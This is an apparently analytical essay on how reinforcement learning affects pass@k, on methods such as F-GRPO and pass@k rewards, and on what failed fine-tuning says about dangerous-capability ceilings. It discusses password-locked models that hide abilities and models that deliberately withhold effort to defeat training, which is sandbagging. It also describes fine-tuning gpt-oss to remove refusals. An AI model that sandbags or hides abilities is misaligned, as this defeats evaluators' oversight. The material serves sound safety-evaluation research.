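The paper's tables don't fully support its summary that base models consistently outperform trained ones when k, the number of attempts, is large. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three beat the base model at 256 attempts on the test problems, the best by 0.6 points, or about five problems. All six beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark, by up to 1.2 points. The results fit the more modest claim that a short training run leaves pass@256 roughly unchanged and a longer run of the same kind lowers it.

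Lists of the solved problems show the same tendency. Of 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, because a base model's answers are more varied. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where guesses almost never pass a full set of tests. Raising the trained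 model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped a little but did not close the gap.

### What a crossing does to a measured ceiling

On a single task, pass@k rises whenever p rises. If training raised p on every task, the trained model would have a higher average pass@k at every k. The two models' average pass@k curves can cross only if training raises p on some tasks and lowers it on others.

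Suppose a base model solves half the tasks in a test 20% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.05%. The average score on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With ten attempts per task, the base model can be expected to solve 49% of the tasks at least once and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model reaches 96% and the trained model 56%.

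An evaluator who tests only the trained model would put the ceiling at 56%. That is correct for customers of a hosted service who can't use the base model, but too low for anyone who can get the base model's weights, which developers of open models often publish alongside the trained version. The figure may also mislead the developer, whose next training run may start from the same base model and favour different tasks. Evaluators should therefore test the base model too, with many attempts, whenever other people could get it or the developer intends to train it again.

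Base models are awkward to test because they often ignore the requested format. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison equal. The base models might have done even better with such examples.

### How training loses rare solutions

GRPO can reinforce only the solutions that appear in a group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing a particular rare solution. Let μ be the total probability of all correct solutions to a task, and τ the probability of the rare kind. For a group of G attempts the chance is

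(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare solution. The other two subtract the groups that leave the model unchanged because every attempt succeeds in a common way or every attempt fails. With μ at 50% and τ at 1%, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Groups of eight, a common choice, nearly always change the model without including the rare solution. The result is lower for groups of two because they often leave the model unchanged, and for groups of 256 because they usually include the rare solution.

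Training can make a correct solution less likely when the sampled group doesn't include it. Suppose a model chooses directly between a common correct solution (60%), a rare correct one (1%) and a wrong answer (39%), and a group of eight contains five common solutions and three wrong answers. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.375 for each common solution and −0.625 for each wrong answer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1875 to the common solution's score, subtracts the same amount from the wrong answer's and leaves the rare solution's unchanged. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, they are 68.5% for the common solution, 0.95% for the rare one and 30.6% for the wrong answer. The model has become more accurate, but the rare solution has lost about a twentieth of its probability.

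The rare solution loses probability here because the common one is already more likely than the wrong answer. If the common solution had started at 30% and the wrong answer at 69%, some of the probability taken from the wrong answer would have gone to the rare solution. In this example, training hurts the rare solution when the model already does well on the task. Plyusov and colleagues prove for a similar model that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled ones falls. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000, training raised the total for every group size, but medium-sized groups concentrated that probability on the fewest answers.

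When training removes a second way to solve a task, pass@k on that task doesn't fall, because the total chance of success has gone up. The loss matters when harder tasks require the rare solution, as in the key-and-hammer puzzle, where the changed chests required the hammer.

Training on one task can also directly lower the success rate on another. *POPE* (2026) calls this ray interference, a competition between tasks that already earn rewards and tasks that don't yet. Plyusov and colleagues found evidence of such losses using mazes with exactly one correct path each. Pass@k still fell early in training, even though there were no alternative solutions to lose.

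### Giving easy tasks less weight

Nobody can see during training which solutions a group has missed, so F-GRPO uses the number of successes, c, as a stand-in. It multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − c/G)^γ

where γ is a setting, usually 0.5. In a group of eight, this multiplies the advantages by 0.94 if one attempt succeeds, 0.71 if four do and 0.35 if seven do. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives a group with one success and a group with seven the same weight, whereas F-GRPO gives the group with one success 2.6 times as much. The factor never exceeds 1, so it helps rare successes only by holding back everything else, and it does nothing for a group without any.

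Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and three others, which covered instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other subjects, pass@1 | Other subjects, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 18.0% | 67.3% |
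| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, penalty for drifting from the base model | 37.2% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

With groups of eight, F-GRPO recovered nearly all of the loss at 256 attempts in mathematics, bringing the model back to the base model's level but not past it. It matched ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 using a quarter of the attempts. Across nine combinations of models and training methods, the new weight raised pass@256 by an average of 3.9 points in mathematics and 4.1 points in other subjects.

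A lower learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points in mathematics, so most of that gain may come from changing the model less. It recovered only 2.0 of the 7.4 points in other subjects, where the choice of which groups to hold back seems to matter more. The penalty for drifting did better than F-GRPO on mathematics at 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues had found that such a penalty made pass@128 much worse, and neither study explains the difference.

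The results in the columns for other subjects are more worrying for a safety assessment. At 256 attempts, some trained versions beat the base model on mathematics, which they had been trained on, but none did on subjects they hadn't been trained on. If larger models behave the same way, a developer that trains a model on mathematics and then tests its knowledge of biology could measure a lower score over many attempts than the base model would get. The science questions are multiple-choice, though, which weakens the comparison because a base model with more varied answers has more chances to guess right.

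### Rewarding success in any of k attempts

Another remedy is to train for pass@k itself. The gradient of pass@k on one task is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On any single task, training for pass@k therefore pushes in the same direction as training for p, but across tasks it gives more weight to those the model rarely solves. For k = 8, the factor is 7.9 on a task with p = 0.1% and 0.06 on a task with p = 50%.

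Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this goal into a change of rewards. If c of the G attempts in a group succeed, each attempt receives

- success: k/G
- failure: (k/G) · [1 − C(G − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(G − 1, k − 1)]

The bracket is the fraction of sets that contain a success, out of all sets of k attempts that include this failure. A failure therefore gets credit for belonging to sets that contain a success. Walder and Karkhanis prove that these rewards give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@k for any k up to G.

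The experiments used a less noisy version, which rewards an attempt only for what it adds to a set of k attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, in a group of G attempts with c successes, a failure gets 0 and a success gets the share of all sets of k in which it is the only success, C(G − c, k − 1) / C(G, k). The table shows both versions for a group of eight attempts and k = 4.

| Successes in the group | First version, success | First version, failure | Less noisy version, success |
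|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A lone success receives almost nine times as much credit as each success in an evenly split group. When six of the eight attempts succeed, every set of four contains a success, so the model learns nothing more from the group.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with groups of 16, once with ordinary rewards (k = 1) and once with k = 8. The hardest tasks came from the easier part of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

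| Model and test | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
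| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and programming, training for success within eight attempts (k = 8) lowered the one-attempt score by a few points and raised the 16-attempt score by more. Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps kept most of the gain without lowering the one-attempt score.

Ordinary training stalled on the grid puzzles. Over the whole run, Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% when the rewards favoured lone successes. The model and the number of attempts per group were the same, so the change of reward made the difference. A developer who had tried only the ordinary method would have concluded that reinforcement learning could hardly teach this model the puzzles.

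Small differences in these results may be unreliable. For Llama on programming with ordinary rewards, the score rose by 0.07 points from one attempt to two and by 1.77 points from two to four. Each extra attempt should add no more than the one before, so the figures probably come from separate samples or checkpoints. The large gains on the grid puzzles don't depend on such small differences. But Walder and Karkhanis measured at most 16 attempts and did not compare their trained models with the base models, so the results don't show whether the method prevents the curves from crossing.

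### Longer runs and larger groups

Some researchers reply that Yue and colleagues studied training runs that were too short. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps and claimed that this expanded what the model could solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings by dividing training into two stages. Early on, the model exploits solutions it already favours, which may narrow the range of problems it can solve. With prolonged training, it explores other solutions, which can widen that range. The 450-step run above would then belong to the early stage. This explanation is plausible, but it gives evaluators no step count at which the second stage begins.

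ProRL's model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took that model and raised the number of attempts per task from 16 to 512. They argue that answers missed by every attempt can work against correct answers during training. On average, an unsampled answer with probability p contributes to a single update in proportion to p²(1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts per task. For an answer with a probability of 1%, the factor (1 − p)^G falls from 85% with 16 attempts to 0.6% with 512.

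About 123 more hours of training with groups of 512 attempts raised the mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.9, the programming score from 52.0 to 53.5, and the score on a set of reasoning puzzles from 61.3 to 62.8. Continuing with groups of 16 for 134 hours raised them to 62.0, 52.7 and 61.5. The larger groups also used the hardware more efficiently, generating about a third more attempts in slightly less time. On a few benchmarks neither method raised scores consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 attempts may not be enough for some of the harder problems.

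These results show that a plateau can come from the training recipe rather than from the model. They don't show that the trained model can solve anything the base model can't, because they compare only average scores and success on one attempt. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from eight attempts to 32. It improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher.

Several of the BroRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which supports the opposite view, that training narrows what a model can reach. The paper counted the questions for which a model gained or lost a verified success after training, and found more losses than gains overall. Chance alone would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average, so the excess of losses is evidence of narrowing. In some of the trained models, word choice became more varied while the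 final answers became less varied, so an evaluator who judges diversity by wording could miss the change.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) claims in its full title that the gain goes "beyond the base model". In F-GRPO's experiments, some trained models went beyond the base model's range and others did not. The evidence so far does not show that reinforcement learning always stays within that range, or that enough of it reliably goes further. The outcome depends on group size, task weighting, run length and how close the test is to the training tasks. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models that developers test for dangerous capabilities.

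### Eliciting an ability or creating one

The disagreement is partly about terminology. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose calling training elicitation when it makes behaviours more reliable that the base model could already produce within a practical budget, and creation when it brings new behaviours within reach. Defining creation strictly, as producing behaviours that previously had zero probability, would be useless because a language model assigns almost every text some tiny probability.

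Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Many training methods reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If R(y) is the reward of answer y, p₀(y) its probability under the base model and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, a rate of one in a billion becomes about one in 45,000, and a rate of zero stays at zero. The first change would look like a new ability to anyone who tested with ten attempts, although the training only reweighted outputs the model could already produce.

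Li and Liu distinguish four situations. The base model may already produce a behaviour often, in which case training just stabilises it. The model may produce the behaviour rarely, so that repeated sampling would reveal it. The behaviour may require a chain of unlikely steps, in which case training must be combined with search, tools or rewards for partial progress. Or the base model may never produce the behaviour, and only new information will help. A stronger model's solutions are one source of such information. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts (k) they tested.

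*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies the base model's role in exploration as a question about computation. The base model matters because a developer can't reinforce a one-in-a-billion success without first making it more common.

Training on other tasks can provide that way, as it did in the key-and-hammer puzzle, where practice on some obstacles taught a model to switch tools on another. The free-energy formula leaves this out because it treats each task separately. By Li and Liu's definition, such training may elicit a skill on easy tasks and so create an ability on hard ones. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

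The definition also depends on a budget. That is awkward for a theory of learning, but it suits a safety assessment, which has to consider a particular attacker's budget anyway.

### A test that would tell them apart

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by whether the base model can produce the behaviour with more attempts. To apply this criterion, researchers could run the base model many times on tasks outside the training set, list the tasks it never solves, and then give the trained model the same number of attempts at those tasks. If training only elicits existing capabilities, the base model should also solve the newly solved tasks when given a larger budget. If training creates capabilities, there should be newly solved tasks at which the base model keeps failing.

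The test needs a control, because the base model will have missed some of the unsolved tasks only by chance. Researchers should therefore give the base model a second round of attempts too, and count only how many more of these tasks the trained model solves. They also need a verifier that lucky guesses can't pass.

If the base model fails 10,000 times and the trained model then succeeds half the time, the 95% upper bound on the base model's success rate is 0.03%, so training has raised the rate at least about 1,700-fold. For anyone limited to a few thousand attempts, training has in effect created the capability. But the base model might still have succeeded once in 5,000 or 50,000 attempts.

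Yue and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive token a high probability. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers resembled those the base model was most likely to write. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide an improbable step that the solution depends on. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million under the base model, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity could therefore look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

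Importance sampling is a better check, at least for short answers. Researchers would draw attempts from the trained model and reweight the successful ones to estimate the base model's success rate. For long solutions, the weights vary enormously and a few unsampled answers may account for most of the true rate, so the estimate will often be too low. A high estimate could still confirm that training elicited an ability the base model already had.

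The answer affects when evaluators have to test. If training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, enough attempts with that model can reveal a dangerous one before anybody reinforces it. But if training creates new abilities, no practical number of attempts with the base model would reveal them, and evaluators have to test again after each substantial round of training.

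## Fine-tuning as a test of the ceiling

Evaluators can fine-tune a model themselves to find out what a developer's next round of training might bring out before it happens. They train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test and then measure the copy. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker could do the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers of such models to assess the range of variants that other people could make, not just the version they release.

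Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of attempts needed to see a rare success. If training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, an evaluator needs 14 attempts instead of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

If the fine-tuned copy succeeds, somebody with the weights and a similar budget could obtain that capability, whether the training uncovered it or created it. A failure is harder to interpret because a score that stays flat throughout training could mean either that the model cannot learn the task or that the training never produced a success to learn from.

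### OpenAI's test of its open-weight model

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on harmful tasks and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

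The researchers continued the model's reinforcement learning with the same software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Part of this training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. The rest was meant to build skill. One copy practiced biology questions with a web browser, and the other practiced capture-the-flag puzzles with a command line. For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

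| Biology test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple choice on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 PhD biologists | Lower | Significantly higher |

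On the long written answers, the released model scored about 0% because it refused every question, while the trained copy scored above the expert baseline. The trained copy remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though its training included data made for that purpose. In four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

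*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a different figure for the multiple-choice test. It reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model but doesn't specify whether this was the released version of gpt-oss-120b or a fine-tuned one.

The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles of high-school, collegiate or unclassified difficulty and held out the professional ones for testing. The trained copy's score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

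Wallace and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the cyber tasks, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and it had already had a lot of training on the skills needed to avoid them.

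OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion only if OpenAI was right that o3 was also below High, which it had judged from a limited number of tests. The comparison with other companies' open models is more reliable. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them, and releasing gpt-oss may make less difference than it appears to.

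### Sampling on top of training

Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve the model's performance by sampling. In biology, they took the most common answer among several attempts, and the score didn't improve. A majority vote discards rare successes, so this result isn't evidence against them.

For the professional cyber puzzles they measured pass@k and fitted the curve

pass@k ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

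where α allows for diminishing returns from repeated attempts. From this they estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would bring the score to 75%. (A caption in the same paper associates "hundreds" of attempts with a target of 50%.) They consider this many attempts feasible against a private copy of some software but a deterrent on a live system.

They call the estimate naive, and it does depend heavily on the chosen formula. They attribute the diminishing returns to correlation between attempts, but independent attempts at puzzles of very different difficulty would also produce them. Suppose a model leaves 80% of the puzzles unsolved after one attempt and 60% after 12. Their formula, fitted to those two points, predicts that 240 attempts will reduce the unsolved share to 25%. Brown and colleagues' curves roughly followed a power law at high coverage, and a power law fitted to the same two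 points predicts that the same reduction will take about 23,000 attempts. If results on the cyber puzzles are closer to the power law, the figure of 367 overstates the danger from repeated attempts.

The error bars on the cyber scores, by contrast, are too narrow. Wallace and colleagues resampled the recorded attempts at each puzzle, calculated pass@12 each time, and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They call this a 95% interval, but it covers only the middle 90% of the resampled scores. If all the recorded attempts at a puzzle failed, every resample fails too, so the puzzle adds nothing to the width of the interval, even though twelve straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

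The paper reports the kind of training, the number of cyber puzzles and the use of the highest available reasoning setting. It doesn't report the group size, the number of attempts per task in training, the number of steps or how rewards were scaled. Readers therefore can't work out how many groups contained a success, which was the best predictor of learning in the key-and-hammer puzzle.

The missing numbers could change how we interpret the flat cyber result. Suppose that a fifth of the 264 puzzles could teach some new skill, that the model shows this skill in one in a thousand attempts at them, and that each group contains 16 attempts. One pass through the puzzles would then produce an average of 0.8 groups with a success. In the puzzle study, small models had even odds of take-off after 35 such groups. Reaching that number here would take about 42 passes, or 177,000 attempts. The paper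 doesn't give enough information to tell whether OpenAI's run was that large or much smaller.

The stopping rule adds to the uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of cyber puzzles to decide when to stop training. This is a standard way to keep a model from memorising its training tasks, but it can end training too early if a skill would have appeared suddenly after a long period without improvement.

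### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

OpenAI couldn't know whether its training had missed anything, because nobody knew what gpt-oss was capable of. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the known ceiling.

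Most of the locked models had about seven billion parameters and usually imitated a model with one billion. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark.

The experiments provide little evidence about prompting. On MMLU, a worked example with the correct answer didn't unlock the model, but Greenblatt and colleagues had trained it to stay locked when shown such examples. They made no special effort to protect the models against cleverer prompts, and they warn that this makes the models a poor test of prompting.

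Demonstrations worked far better. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one domain usually unlocked performance in the others, even when each domain had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, provided them, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own ceiling, regardless of the number of examples. An evaluator who relies on mediocre demonstrations may therefore report a ceiling that reflects the demonstrator's ability as much as the model's.

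### Reinforcement learning from a weak start

Greenblatt and colleagues then withheld the demonstrations and told the locked models only whether each answer was right or wrong. The result depended on how often the model succeeded unaided. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and on explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a billion-parameter model that hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, it produced no good answers to reinforce.

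Greenblatt and colleagues didn't use GRPO, but the methods they did use need successes for similar reasons. One of them, called DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), drew two answers to each of 1,100 problems per round and learned only from pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Such a pair works like a group of two, and both kinds of agreement make it silent. If every problem has the same success probability p, the expected number of useful pairs per round is

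1,100 · 2p(1 − p)

This is 198 for a p of 10%, 22 for 1% and about 2 for 0.1%.

The other main method, expert iteration, made one attempt at each of 640 problems, kept the best 64 answers and fine-tuned the model on them. With p at 10%, nearly all of those 64 answers would be correct. At 1%, only about six would be, and the rest would be random failures. At 0.1%, more than half of the rounds would contain no correct answer, and in those rounds the model would be trained only on its own mistakes.

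The two approaches also worked well together. Fine-tuning briefly on a few answers from a somewhat better model before starting reinforcement learning often led to high accuracy in fewer steps. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier than the validation score indicated also helped. The answers only had to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further, even if they weren't good enough to bring it to the ceiling on their own.

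These locks may be easier to open than any that arise naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models specifically to do the hidden task well, so the ability was readily accessible. They had also trained the weak model to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. They acknowledge that a real model might never show the hidden ability by chance, which would make reinforcement learning less effective. In a smaller experiment with toy models, unlocking took two to four times as many demonstrations when the lock had been part of training from the start.

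Some of the recovery may be an artifact of the fine-tuning method. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's own answers, which contained none of the hidden skill, slightly raised its accuracy. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

### Why one demonstration can replace many attempts

A demonstration is a success that the model doesn't have to find. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator provides a correct answer y, and training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. The update follows

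∇ log P(y)

at full strength, however small P(y) is. In basic reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success, the model must first write y itself, which happens with probability P(y). The average contribution of y to an update is therefore only

P(y) · ∇ log P(y)

Suppose that a solution contains ten decisive tokens to which the model gives a probability of 1% each. The chance that it writes all ten is at most one in 10²⁰, so sampling would not produce this solution in any practical number of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration trains the model on all ten tokens at once, and it pushes hardest on the tokens that the model is least likely to sample. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus the token's probability, which is 0.99 for each decisive token and 0.01 for a token that the model already expects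 with 99% probability.

This explains how a demonstration can teach an improbable step, but not why a single one can unlock a whole task. A single demonstration can do that only if the model already has the ability. In programming, for example, it then only has to change whether the model answers like a good programmer or a bad one, which improves the model's answers to every other problem too. A long solution also gives the model hundreds of tokens of evidence about how it should answer, whereas a multiple-choice answer gives it a single letter, which it can memorise without changing anything else. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is why MMLU took so many more examples.

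A model that lacks an ability needs to learn much more from demonstrations than one that already has it. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on an o3 predecessor's successful solutions to cyber puzzles, but its score on professional puzzles did not improve. The simplest explanation is that gpt-oss had no strong hidden skill for fine-tuning to bring out. But the demonstrations covered only high-school and unclassified puzzles that the o3 predecessor had solved, so they may have contained few examples of the steps that professional puzzles require.

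### The argument that failed training bounds risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true before a developer can treat a score after elicitation as an upper bound. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers how far elicitation works to be "a messy empirical question". Applied to fine-tuning, its argument rests on four premises:

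1. The evaluators have at least as much skill, labour and money as the attacker they stand in for.
2. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
3. Underperforming earns the model a lower reward in training.
4. Where underperforming earns a lower reward, training removes it.

The developer must also be able to extrapolate from the test tasks to the real harm. Redwood focuses mainly on models that underperform deliberately, but the premises are just as necessary if a model fails because it rarely produces the right approach.

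Whether the evaluators match the attacker depends mostly on the budget. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend a seven-figure sum, and the company's own software and staff were probably better than those of nearly anyone who would download the model. But the attacker can wait for training methods to improve. Redwood notes that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test when that happens, and can respond if the result gets worse. After publishing the weights, a developer can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model. Before release, it would have needed to match "the entirety of the ML research community", which Redwood thinks is probably impossible.

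The premise about training tasks can fail when the set of tasks is small. In Redwood's example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it.

Group size can cause the same failure even when the training set looks adequate. For this argument, a task whose groups never contain a success is effectively absent from the training set. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1% per sample, ten passes through a task still leave a 92% chance of no success in any group. Only the tasks on which the model succeeded at least once during training should count, and that set may be much smaller than the one the developer reports.

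The premise about rewards is false in any group where all the attempts fail, because a poor effort then gets no less reward than the others. Reward scaling can't change that, but it does affect the penalty for failing in a group that contains a success. In a group of 64 attempts with one success, each failure has an advantage of −0.016 without division by the standard deviation and −0.126 with it.

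Redwood also points out that the verifier, the person or program marking the answers, may be unable to recognise good work. When successes are rare and the verifier wrongly accepts even a small share of the failures, those failures can outnumber the successes, and training will then mostly reinforce mistakes. The resulting flat curve would reflect the verifier's quality rather than the model's.

The remaining premise is that training removes whatever it punishes. Redwood thinks this is likely when a simple change in behavior would raise the reward, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results with demonstrations support it. But ordinary training settings can prevent this removal. The free-energy formula that Li and Liu use implies that a penalty of strength β = 0.5 for drifting from the base model keeps a success rate of 0.1% from rising above 0.7%, however long training runs. Too small a learning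 rate or too few steps would leave the success curve just as flat.

Redwood adds that a small remaining shortfall may matter. If a model underperforms on only a few of many tasks, training may not correct this, because doing so would barely change the average reward. The shortfall is tolerable when the risk depends on average performance, but not when a single dangerous success is enough.

A model that withholds effort can also make such training fail, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns.

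The argument is therefore valid, but a flat curve does not establish any of its premises. The second and third premises are easy to defend for a model that succeeds in a reasonable share of its attempts before training, because most groups will contain a success. They are weakest for a model that almost never succeeds unaided, which is where a developer would most like to rely on them.

### What has changed since 2025

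By 2026, writers on open-weight models largely agreed that this kind of test was necessary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for it before any open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes it in any worst-case assessment, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

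One of its examples shows how much the result can depend on the number of fine-tuning steps. The best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. An evaluator who stopped after 100 steps might have judged such a model safe, when 1,000 steps would probably have shown that it was not. Filtering the dangerous text out of the training data was over ten times more effective than measures added after training.

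The amount of training material has grown as well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a developer used reinforcement learning to teach its open-weight model to reproduce known software flaws, as part of ordinary product training rather than a safety test. Tens of thousands of human-confirmed tasks of this kind exist, compared with the 264 puzzles in OpenAI's test. If a fifth of the tasks could teach a skill that appears in one attempt in a thousand, a single pass through 20,000 tasks, with groups of 16 attempts, would produce about 64 successful groups, compared with 0.8 for the 264 puzzles. An attacker with that much material could succeed where a test on 264 puzzles had shown no progress.

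MiMo-V2.6's developers also took care with the verifier. They found that existing checks sometimes rejected correct answers or changed their verdict for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and they warn that either error corrupts training. A safety test that used such a check could produce a flat curve because of these errors.

### What a flat curve has to come with

Readers can draw a conclusion from failed training only if the developer states at least the settings below. The last column shows what Wallace and colleagues disclose about their cyber training.

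| Setting | What a flat curve might mean otherwise | OpenAI's cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates before training, with the number of attempts | The skill was too rare to reinforce | Average scores by difficulty |
| Number and difficulty of training tasks | No training task required the skill | 264, none labelled professional |
| Group size and number of groups | Too few groups could contain a success | Not given |
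| Share of groups with a success, over time | There was nothing to learn from | Not given |
| Error rate of the verifier | Training reinforced wrong answers | Not given |
| Reward scaling and treatment of silent groups | Rare successes had too little weight | Not given |
| Learning rate, clipping and drift penalty | The model couldn't move far enough | Not given |
| Token limit per attempt | Attempts ended before they could succeed | Highest reasoning setting, no limit given |
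| Number of steps and stopping rule | Training stopped too early | Stopped by validation score, no step count |
| Number of separate runs | The run was unlucky | Not given |

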